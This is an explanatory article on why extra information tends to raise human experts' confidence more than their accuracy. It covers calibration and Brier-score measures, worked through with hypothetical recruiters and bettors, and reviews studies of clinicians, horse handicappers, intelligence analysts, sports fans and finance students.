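# Why more information can make experts more confident without making them more accurate

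## How are confidence and accuracy compared?

Psychologists who study judgement under uncertainty measure how sure people are and how often they are right, and the first can rise without the second. Suppose a clinician reads a short summary of a patient's history and answers twenty questions about the patient's later life. She then reads the full, accurate file and answers the same questions again. She feels much surer the second time but gets no more of them right. Researchers have reported results of this kind since 1965, when the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had clinicians and students read a case study in four parts. The pattern concerns anyone who gathers information before deciding, from investors to people who select job applicants.

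If a judge becomes more confident but not more accurate, whether that reveals a mistake depends on how the researcher measured confidence, how sure the judge was at the start, and what else changed while the judge was reading.

### The terms and a worked example

Accuracy is the share of judgements that are right. Confidence is the probability a judge gives that their own judgement is right. Someone who is purely guessing should give 50% when there are two possible answers and 20% when there are five. Some researchers ask for a rating instead, perhaps from 1 to 4, but they can conclude less from it. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) points out that a rating of 4 means little outside its experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right.

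Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, the definition used in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994). A negative result means underconfidence. Suppose a recruiter forecasts whether each of 20 applicants will still be in the job after a year. If 12 forecasts are right and her confidence averages 80%, her accuracy is 60% and she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, by Plous, describes a 1977 experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. People were right 53% of the time and their confidence averaged 68%, so they were overconfident by 15 percentage points.

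Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence: of the judgements held at 70%, about 70% are right, and so on up the scale. Suppose the recruiter said 70% for ten applicants and 90% for the other ten, and was right about five and seven of them. A calibrated judge would have been right about seven and nine. Averages alone can hide poor calibration. In an example from Plous, a person is 60% confident on half the questions and 100% confident on the rest, and gets 80% right in both halves. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so overconfidence is zero, yet the person is too timid on half the questions and too sure on the others. (Plous also warns that a reliable assessment takes hundreds of judgements. Twenty will do only for an illustration.)

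Discrimination, often called resolution, is how well a judge's confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* describes one simple measure, which is average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on incorrect ones. For the recruiter, that is 81.7% minus 77.5%, or about 4 points, so she is only slightly more confident when she is right.

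A judge can discriminate well, meaning that her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, and still be badly overconfident. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who gives 90% to every answer she gets right and 80% to every answer she gets wrong, with 60% right overall. Her ratings identify every error, but her confidence averages 86%, so she is 26 points overconfident. A magazine survey that Plous and Philip Zimbardo published in 1984 found poor discrimination. About 3,500 readers were given ten descriptions of an unnamed superpower, guessed whether each was about the United States or the Soviet Union, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. They averaged 4.9 right out of ten, and Plous reports an average correlation of only 0.08 between a respondent's confidence and accuracy. The survey could not measure overconfidence because the ratings were not probabilities.

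One formula holds these quantities together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. In the form that Baranski and Petrusic set out, it splits into

Brier score = p(1 − p) + C − R

where p is overall accuracy. The calibration term C is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of right answers at that level. The discrimination term R is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and overall accuracy. Both averages weight each level by its number of judgements. For the recruiter:

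- p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- C = ½(0.7 − 0.5)² + ½(0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04
- R = ½(0.5 − 0.6)² + ½(0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01

Her score is 0.27, worse than the 0.24 she would have scored by writing 60% beside every name. Her overconfidence therefore hurt her score more than her ability to tell her better forecasts from her worse ones helped it.

Fleming and Lau explain that task difficulty affects measures of discrimination, so the same person will appear to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one. Someone who answers at chance cannot discriminate at all, because their right answers are luck. If extra information makes a task easier, a judge's discrimination score may therefore improve without the judge getting any better at self-assessment.

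### What an ideal judge would do with more information

Greater confidence can be an improvement even when accuracy stays the same. For example, a second recruiter might get 16 of 20 forecasts right but be only 65% confident on average, which makes him 15 points underconfident. After reading the applicants' reference letters, he still gets 16 right but is now 80% confident on average, which matches his accuracy.

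A perfectly rational judge who takes free information before deciding never does worse in expectation and very often does better. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces this theorem to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. If the decision is which answer to give, and only a right answer is rewarded, free, true information cannot lower expected accuracy. The standard form of the theorem assumes that the evidence reveals which of several mutually exclusive possibilities holds, and that the judge revises probabilities by conditioning (ruling out what the evidence excludes and keeping the rest in proportion). The expectation is calculated from the judge's own probabilities, so someone who starts with badly mistaken ones has no such guarantee about how accurate the answers will actually be.

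If a judge stays calibrated, their average confidence equals their accuracy at every stage, so confidence should rise only as much as accuracy does. The size of that rise depends on the cues, which are individual items of information about a case, such as how long an applicant stayed in their last job. A diagnostic cue changes how likely the possible answers are. It might raise an ideal recruiter's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and her average confidence would rise by the same ten points. A redundant cue mostly repeats what earlier cues have shown, so it should leave both accuracy and confidence about the same.

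Researchers need many cases before they can call a rise in confidence unwarranted, because a person can reason correctly from true information and still become more confident in a wrong answer. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks sun is 10% likely, wind 40% and rain 50%, and the day is in fact sunny. She learns, correctly, that it is either sunny or windy, so her probabilities become 20% for sun and 80% for wind. Her best guess has changed from rain, at 50%, to wind, at 80%, and both guesses are wrong.

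### A strong claim and a weaker one

Two different statements circulate about what extra information does. The strong claim is that confidence rises while accuracy stays flat. The weaker claim is that confidence rises faster than accuracy, which may itself be improving. Any result that supports the strong claim supports the weaker one too, but a judge can learn a good deal from new information and still fit the weaker claim. Some invented results, before and after a judge reads more:

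| Result | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim holds | 60% → 60% | 65% → 80% | 5 → 20 |
| Only the weaker claim holds | 60% → 70% | 65% → 85% | 5 → 15 |
| Neither claim holds | 60% → 70% | 65% → 75% | 5 → 5 |
| Underconfident judge catches up | 80% → 80% | 65% → 80% | −15 → 0 |

The last row fits the wording of the strong claim but shows an improvement. Both claims are about changes, so readers also need the final gap between confidence and accuracy to tell whether judges ended up overconfident.

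The strong claim, that accuracy does not improve at all, is hard to establish because "no significant improvement" may only mean that the experiment was small. With 20 forecasts and a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone typically moves the observed figure by about 11 percentage points, so a real gain of five points would be hard to detect. With 400 independent forecasts, the typical error is still about 2.5 points. Good evidence for flat accuracy is an estimate precise enough to rule out any gain large enough to matter. A fall in accuracy would be more striking, and *The illusion of knowledge: When more information reduces accuracy and increases confidence* (2007) reports one. In its betting experiment, fans who knew the names of the teams earned less money than fans who did not, but believed that the knowledge helped them.

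To support the weaker claim, a researcher has to show that confidence rose by more percentage points than accuracy did. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) makes a claim of this kind, concluding from three studies that judges who received more information gained more in confidence than in accuracy. This comparison requires confidence to be expressed as a probability. If confidence rises by one step on a seven-point scale and accuracy rises by five percentage points, the two gains have no common unit and can't be compared. A rating scale is enough for the strong claim, which requires only that confidence rises and accuracy does not.

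### Instalments or separate groups

Experimenters vary the amount of information in two main ways. They either give it to the same judge in stages and ask for new answers after each stage, as Oskamp did, or give different amounts to separate groups, each of which answers once.

When judges receive information in instalments, researchers can compare each judge's later answers with his or her earlier ones. Some people habitually say 90% where others would say 70%, and looking only at how each person's figures change removes the effect of that habit. Researchers can also see at which point confidence moved. But by the last instalment, a judge has also spent longer on the case and answered the same questions several times, and may want to stand by earlier answers. Repeated answering alone may raise confidence.

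*Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance* (Paese, 1988) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 278 men predicted the overall performance of 50 to 100 professional baseball players from various performance measures, without feedback. Confidence rose with effort and with experience of the task, while accuracy rose under some conditions and stayed the same under others. The amount of relevant information had only small effects on confidence, in the direction Paese expected, but that comparison had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Participants did not answer the same question about the same player repeatedly, so the study is only loosely comparable to giving people information in instalments. Confidence was lowest when participants had already made decisions based on their judgements, which does not fit well with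 the idea that people defend their earlier commitments.

When judges receive information in stages, answering repeatedly might itself raise their confidence. Experimenters can check for this by adding a control group that answers just as many times but receives nothing new. Any rise in that group's confidence comes from something other than new information. The order of the material can also affect the results. If every judge reads the most diagnostic cues first, accuracy will level off because the later pages contain little of use, and the experiment won't show how the amount of information affects accuracy in general. Experimenters can avoid this problem by shuffling the order for different judges, if the material allows it.

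Researchers can avoid asking the same people repeatedly by giving different information to separate groups. In *The illusion of knowledge*, half the participants received the team names in addition to the other information, so the study compared people who had the names with people who did not. If people are assigned at random and the groups are large, a difference in confidence is hard to attribute to anything except the information. The groups have to be large because individual habits with the confidence scale no longer cancel within each person. This design can show that better-informed people are more confident than less-informed people, but not how confidence builds up in one person who keeps reading, such as a clinician with a growing file. A finding that appears both with separate groups and when each person receives information in instalments deserves more trust than one that depends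 on instalments alone.

### Overestimating a score and being too precise

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence." Overestimation is thinking that one performed better than one did, as when a student who got three of ten quiz questions right believes he got five. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are correct. Researchers usually detect it by asking people for a range that should contain an unknown number, such as the length of the Nile, with 90% probability. In the studies the paper cites, such ranges contain the true value less than half the time. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to other people, so it does not arise when people rate only their own answers.

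The most common way of measuring confidence does not separate overestimation from overprecision. About 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted asked people for the probability that they had got a particular item right. On a single two-choice question, being too sure of the answer and expecting too good a result are the same thing. To separate them, researchers can ask about a whole set of answers, for instance how many of the 20 forecasts the recruiter thinks she got right. If she said 13, she might be overestimating by only one forecast, or 5 percentage points, even though her item-by-item confidence exceeded her accuracy by 20 points. She would then have a fair idea of her overall record but would have been too confident in each forecast as she made it.

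The distinction also affects whether a result is likely to apply to other tasks. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores rather than overestimate them (part of the hard-easy effect), while Moore and Healy find overprecision more persistent. The effect of extra information might therefore disappear on easy material if it mainly inflated people's expected scores, but there would be less reason to expect this if it mainly made them too sure of each belief. Oskamp's readers gave a probability for each question, so their answers cannot show whether the extra pages produced overestimation or overprecision.

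## What did the studies of psychologists, handicappers and intelligence analysts show?

In his 1965 study, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp gave 32 judges a four-part file that followed the life of a man called Joseph Kidd in chronological order. Only eight of the judges were clinical psychologists, and the other 24 were students. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's personality, choosing from five options, and stated how confident they were in each answer. Oskamp knew the correct answers.

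The judges started a little above the 20% expected from blind guessing, in both accuracy and confidence:

| After instalment | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 |

Over the whole file, the judges' average accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points and their average confidence by 19.6. The average judge got 6.5 of the 25 questions right after the first instalment and 7 after the last, while the judges' stated probabilities implied about 8 right answers at the start and 13 at the end.

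Individually, 14 judges became more accurate, six stayed level and 12 became less accurate, which is close to the even split expected from coin tosses. But 30 of the 32 became more confident, and coin tosses would produce a split that lopsided about once in four million attempts.

Oskamp's judges also changed fewer answers at each stage. Their total score hardly moved, so they must have given up about as many right answers as they gained, and some of the changes probably swapped one wrong option for another. Most of the answers they settled on were wrong, though an observer might have taken the settling as a sign that they were getting closer to the truth.

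### How much Oskamp's result can bear

Oskamp's figures support the claim that confidence rose faster than accuracy much better than they support the claim that accuracy did not rise. If the judges' answers had varied independently, chance would typically have moved the average change in accuracy by about two points, so the data fit a true gain of up to six points or a small loss. Even a six-point gain would be less than a third of the rise in confidence.

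Final accuracy was also not significantly above chance. Someone guessing on 25 five-option questions gets 5 right on average, and 7 or more about one time in five. A success rate of 27.8% would be remarkable for 800 independent guesses, but the 800 answers here weren't independent, because all 32 judges answered the same 25 questions about the same man. One question with a tempting wrong option could mislead most of the judges, and one easy question could raise nearly everybody's score.

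Accuracy may have stayed flat because the file contained few cues that helped answer these questions. In that case, even an ideal reader would have scored only a little above 20% at every stage, and the judges might have made good use of what they read. Their only mistake would then have been their confidence, which should have stayed near 20% too.

Oskamp pointed out that some of the wrong options were "seductive". Suppose a file describes a shy boy, and a question asks how he behaved at his first job. Most readers will choose an option that fits a shy boy, and if he was outgoing at work, they will be wrong. More pages about his shyness will make them surer. With enough questions like that, accuracy could fall below chance, however skilled the readers were. So 27.8% is a poor guide to how well clinicians generally predict things about their patients, and different questions could have produced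 a much higher score. Oskamp's questions may have contained more misleading appearances than a clinician's ordinary work does, although people do meet them outside experiments and a well-calibrated judge would allow for them.

The difficulty of the questions might explain the 7 points of overconfidence after the first instalment, since we expect overconfidence from the hard-easy effect whenever people get only a quarter of their answers right. Difficulty doesn't readily explain the growth to 25 points, because the questions were about as hard for the judges at the end as at the beginning.

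Repetition is a more serious rival explanation. Participants read new pages before each new round of answers, and no control group kept answering after reading only the first instalment, so we can't tell how much of the 19.6-point rise in confidence came from answering the same questions repeatedly.

The experiment also used only one file about one man, which all the judges read in the same order. Eight clinicians are too few to show whether professionals differ from students, so Oskamp's result is mainly evidence about people with some training in psychology, not about 32 experts, as some accounts present it.

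### Slovic's handicappers

Eight years later Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, described an experiment that avoided several of these problems. All his judges were experts, and they worked on many cases instead of one. The right answers came from the results of real races, so nobody had to write tempting wrong options.

The source for the handicapper study is less solid than its fame suggests. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) was a talk to the Institute for Quantitative Research in Finance in Napa, California, about why people fail to stick to decision rules they have set for themselves. Slovic used the handicappers as one of his examples while his team was still conducting the study. Decision Research's *Reports & Presentations*, a list from the institute where Slovic later worked, records the talk only as a conference paper.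 Big Al (2020), in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, posted a long extract that includes the main results. Some details of the procedure come from the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter by Richards Heuer, who wrote about the psychology of judgement for the agency's analysts.

A handicapper predicts the outcome of horse races, usually from a past-performance chart, a printed table of what each horse has done recently. Slovic was studying the stress of information overload and chose handicapping because, like investment analysis, it requires people to combine large amounts of numerical information.

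He picked eight handicappers for their expertise and showed each of them a list of 88 variables from these charts. According to the CIA chapter, the list included the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse last ran. Each handicapper chose the five variables he would want if limited to five, and then the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if allowed more, so he always worked with the variables he preferred.

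The handicappers then received real data on 40 past races, which the researchers had disguised so that nobody could recognise the horses. For each race, a handicapper predicted the top five horses in order of finish, first with his 5 variables and then with 10, 20 and 40. Each handicapper therefore made 160 predictions, and he rated his confidence in each from 0 to 100%.

On average, the handicappers were as accurate with 5 variables as with 10, 20 or 40. All eight became more confident as they received more information. In the extract that Big Al posted, Slovic warns that the flat average is "somewhat misleading", because three handicappers became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same.

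The experiment was too small to show that extra information helps some experts and harms others. If a handicapper's true rate is one winner in four, luck will typically move his score over 40 races by about seven percentage points. Some handicappers will therefore appear to improve and others to decline even if the extra variables make no difference to any of them. To find out whether the two who improved really used the information better, Slovic would have needed to test them again on new races.

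According to Heuer's CIA chapter, the handicappers' confidence matched their accuracy well when they had only five variables. If that is right, they became overconfident only when they received more variables, whereas Oskamp's judges were already overconfident after the first instalment. There is a small problem with comparing the handicappers' confidence and accuracy, though. Heuer describes confidence as each man's confidence in his prediction, which was a ranking of five horses, but accuracy as success in picking the winner. A man who is 30% sure of his winner should be much less sure of his whole ranking, so the two figures are comparable only if the handicappers took the question to be about the winner.

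The flat accuracy is less surprising because each handicapper put what he considered the best cues first, so the later ones were likely to be less diagnostic or redundant. For example, a horse's finishing position in its last race already reflects much of what its speed in that race would show. A handicapper who had received five variables at random might well have gained from more. But the ordering doesn't justify the rise in confidence. A handicapper who ranked a variable fortieth had already judged it to be of little use, so he had no good reason to become surer when he saw it.

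As in Oskamp's experiment, the handicappers judged the same cases again each time they received more information, so repetition may have contributed to their confidence here too.

### More variables, less consistent rankings

Slovic had the handicappers judge races a second time, and he compared the two rankings. This was the result that mattered most for his talk, though most retellings leave it out. Suppose a handicapper first ranks five horses A, B, C, D, E and later ranks them B, C, A, D, E. Slovic measured the inconsistency in three ways:

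- whether the first-place horse had changed (here it has, from A to B)
- how many of the five ranks had changed (three)
- the sum of the differences in rank (A moves by two places, B and C by one each, which makes four)

By all three measures, the handicappers were considerably inconsistent, and they became more so as they received more information. They were therefore growing more confident in rankings they were less likely to reproduce.

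Inconsistency might also explain why accuracy stayed flat. Imagine a handicapper whose method, applied without slips, picks the winner in 30% of races with 5 variables and in 34% with 40. When he slips, he picks the winner only 10% of the time. If he slips in a tenth of races with 5 variables and in a quarter of races with 40, his accuracy is

- with 5 variables: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%
- with 40 variables: 0.75 × 34% + 0.25 × 10% = 28%

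The extra variables contain useful information, but he applies his method less reliably and loses all of the benefit. These numbers are invented, and we can't tell from Slovic's results whether anything like this happened to his handicappers. If it did, a simple formula that applied each man's own method to all 40 variables might have beaten him.

That possibility also fits the talk, in which Slovic argued that two flaws in human thinking, random error and systematic bias, undermine people's policies, often without their noticing. A handicapper would have some reason to lower his confidence if he saw his two rankings side by side, but not if he saw only the latest one, with 40 variables in front of him.

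### How the results reached intelligence analysts

Heuer brought both experiments to the attention of intelligence analysts. He published his argument in 1979 in *Studies in Intelligence*, a journal for the American intelligence services, and an edited version became the fifth chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). He took the handicapper experiment from Slovic's unpublished manuscript, which he cites, but later writers have sometimes credited the CIA with the research. Powell (2005), in *Horse Racing and the CIA*, described the experiment as a study done by the agency. In the preface to his book, Heuer explains that he reviewed the work of cognitive psychologists, selected the findings that seemed most relevant to analysts and put them into language analysts could understand. He also expected that psychologists might complain of oversimplification.

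Heuer wrote with a practical purpose at a time when the intelligence services were spending heavily on collecting information and managers of analysis complained that comparatively little money went to improving analytical methods. Many people assumed that a lack of information was the main obstacle to accurate judgements. Heuer associated that assumption with the "mosaic theory", in which analysts gather small pieces until a picture emerges. He thought analysts typically form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit it. If experts gain little accuracy from more information, extra money might do more good in analysis than in collection.

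Heuer concluded that once experienced analysts have the minimum information needed for an informed judgement, more information generally doesn't make them more accurate but does make them more confident, to the point of overconfidence. This goes well beyond the experiments his chapter reports, none of which gave working intelligence analysts different amounts of information. The chapter's evidence on confidence comes from eight handicappers and Oskamp's 32 judges. Heuer wrongly calls all 32 judges psychologists, which makes the evidence about experts look stronger than it was.

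The CIA chapter's other studies didn't measure what happens to accuracy and confidence when experts receive more information. In one, medical students who described their approach as thorough data collection made less accurate diagnoses than average, while forming and testing hypotheses seemed to guide a more efficient search. But nobody had assigned the students an approach, so the weaker students may simply have been the ones who collected everything, and Heuer reports nothing about their confidence. In another study, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed the variables. A statistical model of their predictions described their weighting more accurately than their own explanations did. The chapter mentions at least eight studies of this type, including one on forecasts of social and economic growth in poor countries,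 which an intelligence analyst might well cover. These studies suggest that experts rely on fewer cues than they think they do.

Heuer's case for applying the results to analysts therefore depends on his view that the experiments reflect basic human processes, which affect the analysis of any subject. Slovic had also extrapolated from the results, telling his audience that he expected them to apply wherever skilled people combine large amounts of quantitative information. The variety of the judges gives the case for generalizing some weight. Clinicians, psychology students and racing experts have little in common professionally, yet their confidence rose in much the same way.

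A lack of feedback might make the problem worse in intelligence work. A handicapper learns the result of every race he bets on, but Heuer observed that analysts get little systematic feedback, and that when an event they foresaw occurs, they often can't tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave. People who rarely discover their mistakes have little chance to correct their confidence, so overconfidence among analysts is plausible, although this doesn't show how extra information affects them.

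There are also good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to all intelligence analysis. Heuer noted in the CIA chapter that researchers can run such experiments in any field where experts use a finite number of identifiable kinds of information to make judgements that someone can later check. Horse racing and many stock market forecasts fit that description, but a good deal of political intelligence doesn't. Heuer called such work "conceptually driven". Its questions have no neat boundaries, and the analyst's assumptions about how a country works matter at least as much as the data. He contrasted it with "data-driven" work, such as assessing whether a military division is ready for combat, where analysts broadly agree on the procedure and accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. By his own account, more information should help with data-driven work. He most wanted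 analysts to take the warning seriously in conceptually driven work, which least resembles the experiments.

Heuer warned readers not to take the experimental findings at face value, because additional information sometimes improves accuracy, and contradictory information can reduce an analyst's confidence. Each new variable the handicappers received added only a little to what they had, but an analyst who reads that an army has cancelled all leave may have to abandon the current estimate. Heuer therefore distinguished four types of new information, and thought that most of what reaches analysts belongs to the types that do little for accuracy.

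### A defence-funded study with volunteers

The American military took an interest in overconfidence at about the same time. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored the eight experiments that Fischhoff and Slovic reported in *A Little Learning* (1978). They introduced the problem with the example of an intelligence officer who receives reports of manoeuvres and has to decide whether they are exercises or the early stages of an attack. The officer's confidence may determine whether anyone gathers more information first. But the participants were paid volunteers who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student newspaper.

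Fischhoff and Slovic gave people a few practice examples to study, rather than more cues about each case. One group saw the examples with the correct answers and the other saw them without. Everyone then judged new cases, choosing between two answers and giving a probability from 50% to 100% that the choice was right. The researchers had picked tasks that they believed nobody could learn from so few examples. They predicted that people who saw the answers would become more confident but no more accurate.

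| Task | Accuracy, without → with answers | Average confidence, without → with answers | Overconfidence (points), without → with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European or American handwriting | 53.3% → 77.0% | 64.5% → 74.5% | 11.2 → −2.5 |
| Malignant or benign ulcers | 58.5% → 76.3% | 59.9% → 70.2% | 1.4 → −6.1 |
| Stocks rising or falling | 44.0% → 49.3% | 67.1% → 64.3% | 22.9 → 15.0 |
| Horse racing | 39.1% → 41.5% | 65.1% → 60.3% | 26.0 → 18.8 |

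The prediction failed. On handwriting and ulcers, the people who saw the answers were about ten points more confident, but their accuracy was higher by considerably more, and they ended up slightly underconfident. Fischhoff and Slovic were surprised that people could learn these two tasks from a handful of examples. On stocks and horse racing, the volunteers learned little, and both groups did worse than chance. Both were heavily overconfident, but those who had seen the answers were a little less so.

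Fischhoff and Slovic concluded from the whole series of experiments that studying solved examples neither increased nor decreased overconfidence. About 80% of the participants in each experiment were overconfident. The researchers suspected that even slight familiarity with a task gives people plenty of ideas about how to do it, which they assume are correct without testing them properly.

Slovic's experts became more confident with each additional batch of variables, while the horse-racing volunteers who received the answers to their practice examples were about five points less confident than those who didn't. The experts and volunteers differed in expertise as well as in what they received, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, people can use solved examples, but not extra variables describing a horse, to find out that their theory about horses doesn't work.

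## Did later experiments find the same thing?

Several later experiments found that people who received more information gained more confidence than accuracy. The effect on accuracy varied. Accuracy rose a little when football experts saw more statistics, but fell when basketball fans learned which teams were playing and when MBA students read news about companies whose earnings they were forecasting. It didn't measurably change when business students read more about a share or when undergraduates read more about a patient. It is unclear whether confidence rose in the two most recent studies.

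### Football games without the team names

One of the three studies by Tsai and colleagues closely resembles Slovic's experiment with the handicappers. Art Markman, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, summarised it for The Health Care Blog. College football experts predicted games without knowing which schools were playing. For each game, they first saw six measures of each team's performance so far that season, such as the average number of yards gained. They predicted the winner and the margin of victory, and rated their confidence. They then answered again after each of four more sets of six measures, which brought the total to 30.

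With six measures, the experts picked the winner about 63% of the time and were about 68% confident. With all 30, they were right 67% of the time and 79% confident. Their overconfidence grew from about 5 percentage points to 12.

These figures support the claim that confidence rises faster than accuracy, but not the stronger claim that accuracy doesn't rise at all. The share of wrong predictions fell from 37% to 33%, an improvement that would matter to anyone who bets on football regularly, although Markman writes that accuracy "stayed the same". Tsai and colleagues think judges don't allow for their own limited ability to use additional information.

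The gap could still be expensive. Suppose an expert can risk £3 to win £1 by betting on his prediction. The bet is worth taking only if he has more than a 75% chance of being right. With six measures he is 68% confident, so he refuses. With 30 measures he is 79% confident, so he accepts. He is right only 67% of the time, which is slightly more often than with six measures, so he loses an average of 32p per bet.

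The experts in the football study scored well above the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin, and they still became more overconfident as they read. This removes one doubt about Oskamp's result. His judges scored little better than blind guessing, perhaps because no reader could have learned much from the file.

They also began with only a small gap between confidence and accuracy, as Slovic's handicappers did. According to *Additional information*, a chapter on ways to improve decisions, the handicappers picked 17% of the winners in ten-horse races when they had 5 variables, and expected to pick 19%. With 40 variables they still picked 17% but expected to pick more than 30%.

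### Basketball games with and without the names

The football experts answered questions about each game five times, so repetition may have raised their confidence. Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov avoided that problem in *The illusion of knowledge* by comparing people given different information. In four experiments, participants predicted basketball games sampled from a National Basketball Association season. Everyone saw statistics such as the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half also saw the team names.

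Basketball fans were more confident when they knew the teams' names, and they believed the names improved their predictions. But the names made their predictions less accurate, because the fans relied less on the statistics. One reason was that they tended to bet on the more familiar team even when the statistics favoured its opponent.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the team that the statistics favour wins 75% of games, so someone who always backs it is right 75% of the time. A fan who knows the names backs the other team in one game out of five, and chooses those games no better than at random. His accuracy is

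0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%

He knows more than before, but his accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points. To gain from the names, he would have to recognise games in which the underdog is more likely than not to win. He probably won't manage that if he mostly switches to underdogs because he has heard of them.

The harm came from how people used the names, since a perfectly rational judge would have done no worse with them. A financial incentive did not remove the harm, because fans in the betting experiment kept trusting the names while earning less.

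A team name also differs from one more statistic because it reminds a fan of star players, old rivalries and last week's upset, much of which the win record already reflects. The fan then has to weigh all these memories. Tsai and colleagues withheld team names from their football experts, which may be why accuracy rose slightly in their study and fell in the basketball one. This is only a guess, because the sports, participants and designs differed too.

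Other researchers have found that people predict less accurately when they concentrate on details, even when they receive no new information. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes an analysis by Suk and colleagues of 1.9 billion bets from Korea's largest sports-betting company. Between 2008 and 2010, people who bet on whether a soccer team would win or lose predicted the result better than people who bet on the score. The researchers found the same pattern in laboratory studies where they assigned participants to one type of bet, which suggests that the difference didn't arise only because worse predictors chose to bet on scores.

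Researchers disagree about the reason. Suk and colleagues think that people who bet on a win or a loss do better because they rely on general information. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* rules out that explanation for a similar effect, along with fatigue and thinking too hard. It concludes that after predicting details of a game, people give less weight to the information that best predicts the winner, presumably because less useful details are fresh in their minds. Something similar happened to the basketball fans. But the effect appears only in certain games, so thinking about details doesn't always make predictions worse.

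### Company news and earnings forecasts

Davis, Lohse and Kottemann (1994), in *Harmful Effects of Seemingly Helpful Information on Forecasts of Stock Earnings*, tested whether news helps people forecast company earnings. MBA students from an advanced finance course used a computer system designed to resemble those that professionals used. They made forecasts from disguised data about real companies, either alone, with redundant news added, or with non-redundant news added.

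Redundant news made the students significantly more confident and their forecasts significantly less accurate, though it should have changed neither. News that was not redundant raised their confidence even further, and their forecasts were again less accurate than those they made from the basic data. Both results go beyond the strong claim, because accuracy fell instead of staying the same.

One possible reason that repetition made the forecasts worse is that the students counted the same evidence twice. If a company's figures suggest that earnings will grow by 5%, and an article reports its recent growth with enthusiasm, an ideal forecaster would leave her forecast at 5%. A forecaster who treats the article as separate evidence might raise it to 8% and also feel surer, because two sources now seem to agree.

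News can also tell readers something the accounts don't without helping them predict next quarter's earnings, as an article about a company's new head office might. The students apparently thought such news was more useful than it was. But the result could depend partly on which companies and articles the researchers chose. If the articles happened to be positive about companies that later did badly, sensible readers would have become less accurate too, much as Oskamp's "seductive" options could mislead a competent clinician. A study with many randomly chosen companies and articles would help to settle this.

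Professional analysts might handle the news better than MBA students, but training doesn't guarantee it. In *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, Yates, McDaniel and Brown asked finance students to give probabilities for quarterly changes in companies' share prices and earnings. Graduate students were less accurate than undergraduates, and the students as a whole would have done better to call every range of price changes equally likely. This is only indirect evidence here, because the experiment compared people with different amounts of training, not different amounts of information about a company. It does suggest that people who know more about finance can make worse forecasts.

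### Feeling better informed about a share

A more recent stock-market experiment shows how much the answer depends on what researchers count as confidence. In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three shares three months ahead. For each share, the students also gave a lower and an upper bound, with no more than a 5% chance of the price crossing either one. The most accurate forecasters won prizes of €10 to €20.

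The three shares came with different amounts of information:

- a price chart and past returns for the share and the market
- the same kind of material, plus figures from the company's accounts, such as book value and operating profit
- all of these, plus facts such as the number of employees and the location of the headquarters, and some general remarks about why share prices change

After each forecast, the students rated from 0 to 10 whether they had received all the relevant information. The average rating was 4.0 with the least information, 5.2 with the middle amount and 5.7 with the most. But their forecasts were no more accurate with more information, and the ranges they gave were no narrower. The ranges implied a typical variation in returns of 7.3%, 7.1% and 7.5% respectively.

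Oehler and colleagues call the extra material "placebic" because, like a placebo, it made the students feel better informed without improving their forecasts. The experiment supports the strong claim if we treat that feeling as confidence, but if we judge confidence by the width of the ranges, it didn't rise and neither claim holds. The ranges are the better guide because anyone can check whether a price ends up inside one, and because a student can feel well informed about a company and still realise that its share price is hard to predict.

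In a separate test with ten range estimates, the participants averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0.1 meant neither overconfident nor underconfident and 1 meant extremely overconfident. They were already far too precise rather than unusually cautious, but the extra information about shares didn't make them more precise.

The students even became slightly less confident of winning when they had more information. They put the chance of winning no prize at 73% with the least information, 75% with the middle amount and 76% with the most. Three prizes were available for each share in groups of about 50 people, so the true average chance of winning nothing was over 90%, and the students were too optimistic at every level of information. Oehler and colleagues suggest that the extra material may have overwhelmed them, or that they expected their rivals to make better use of it.

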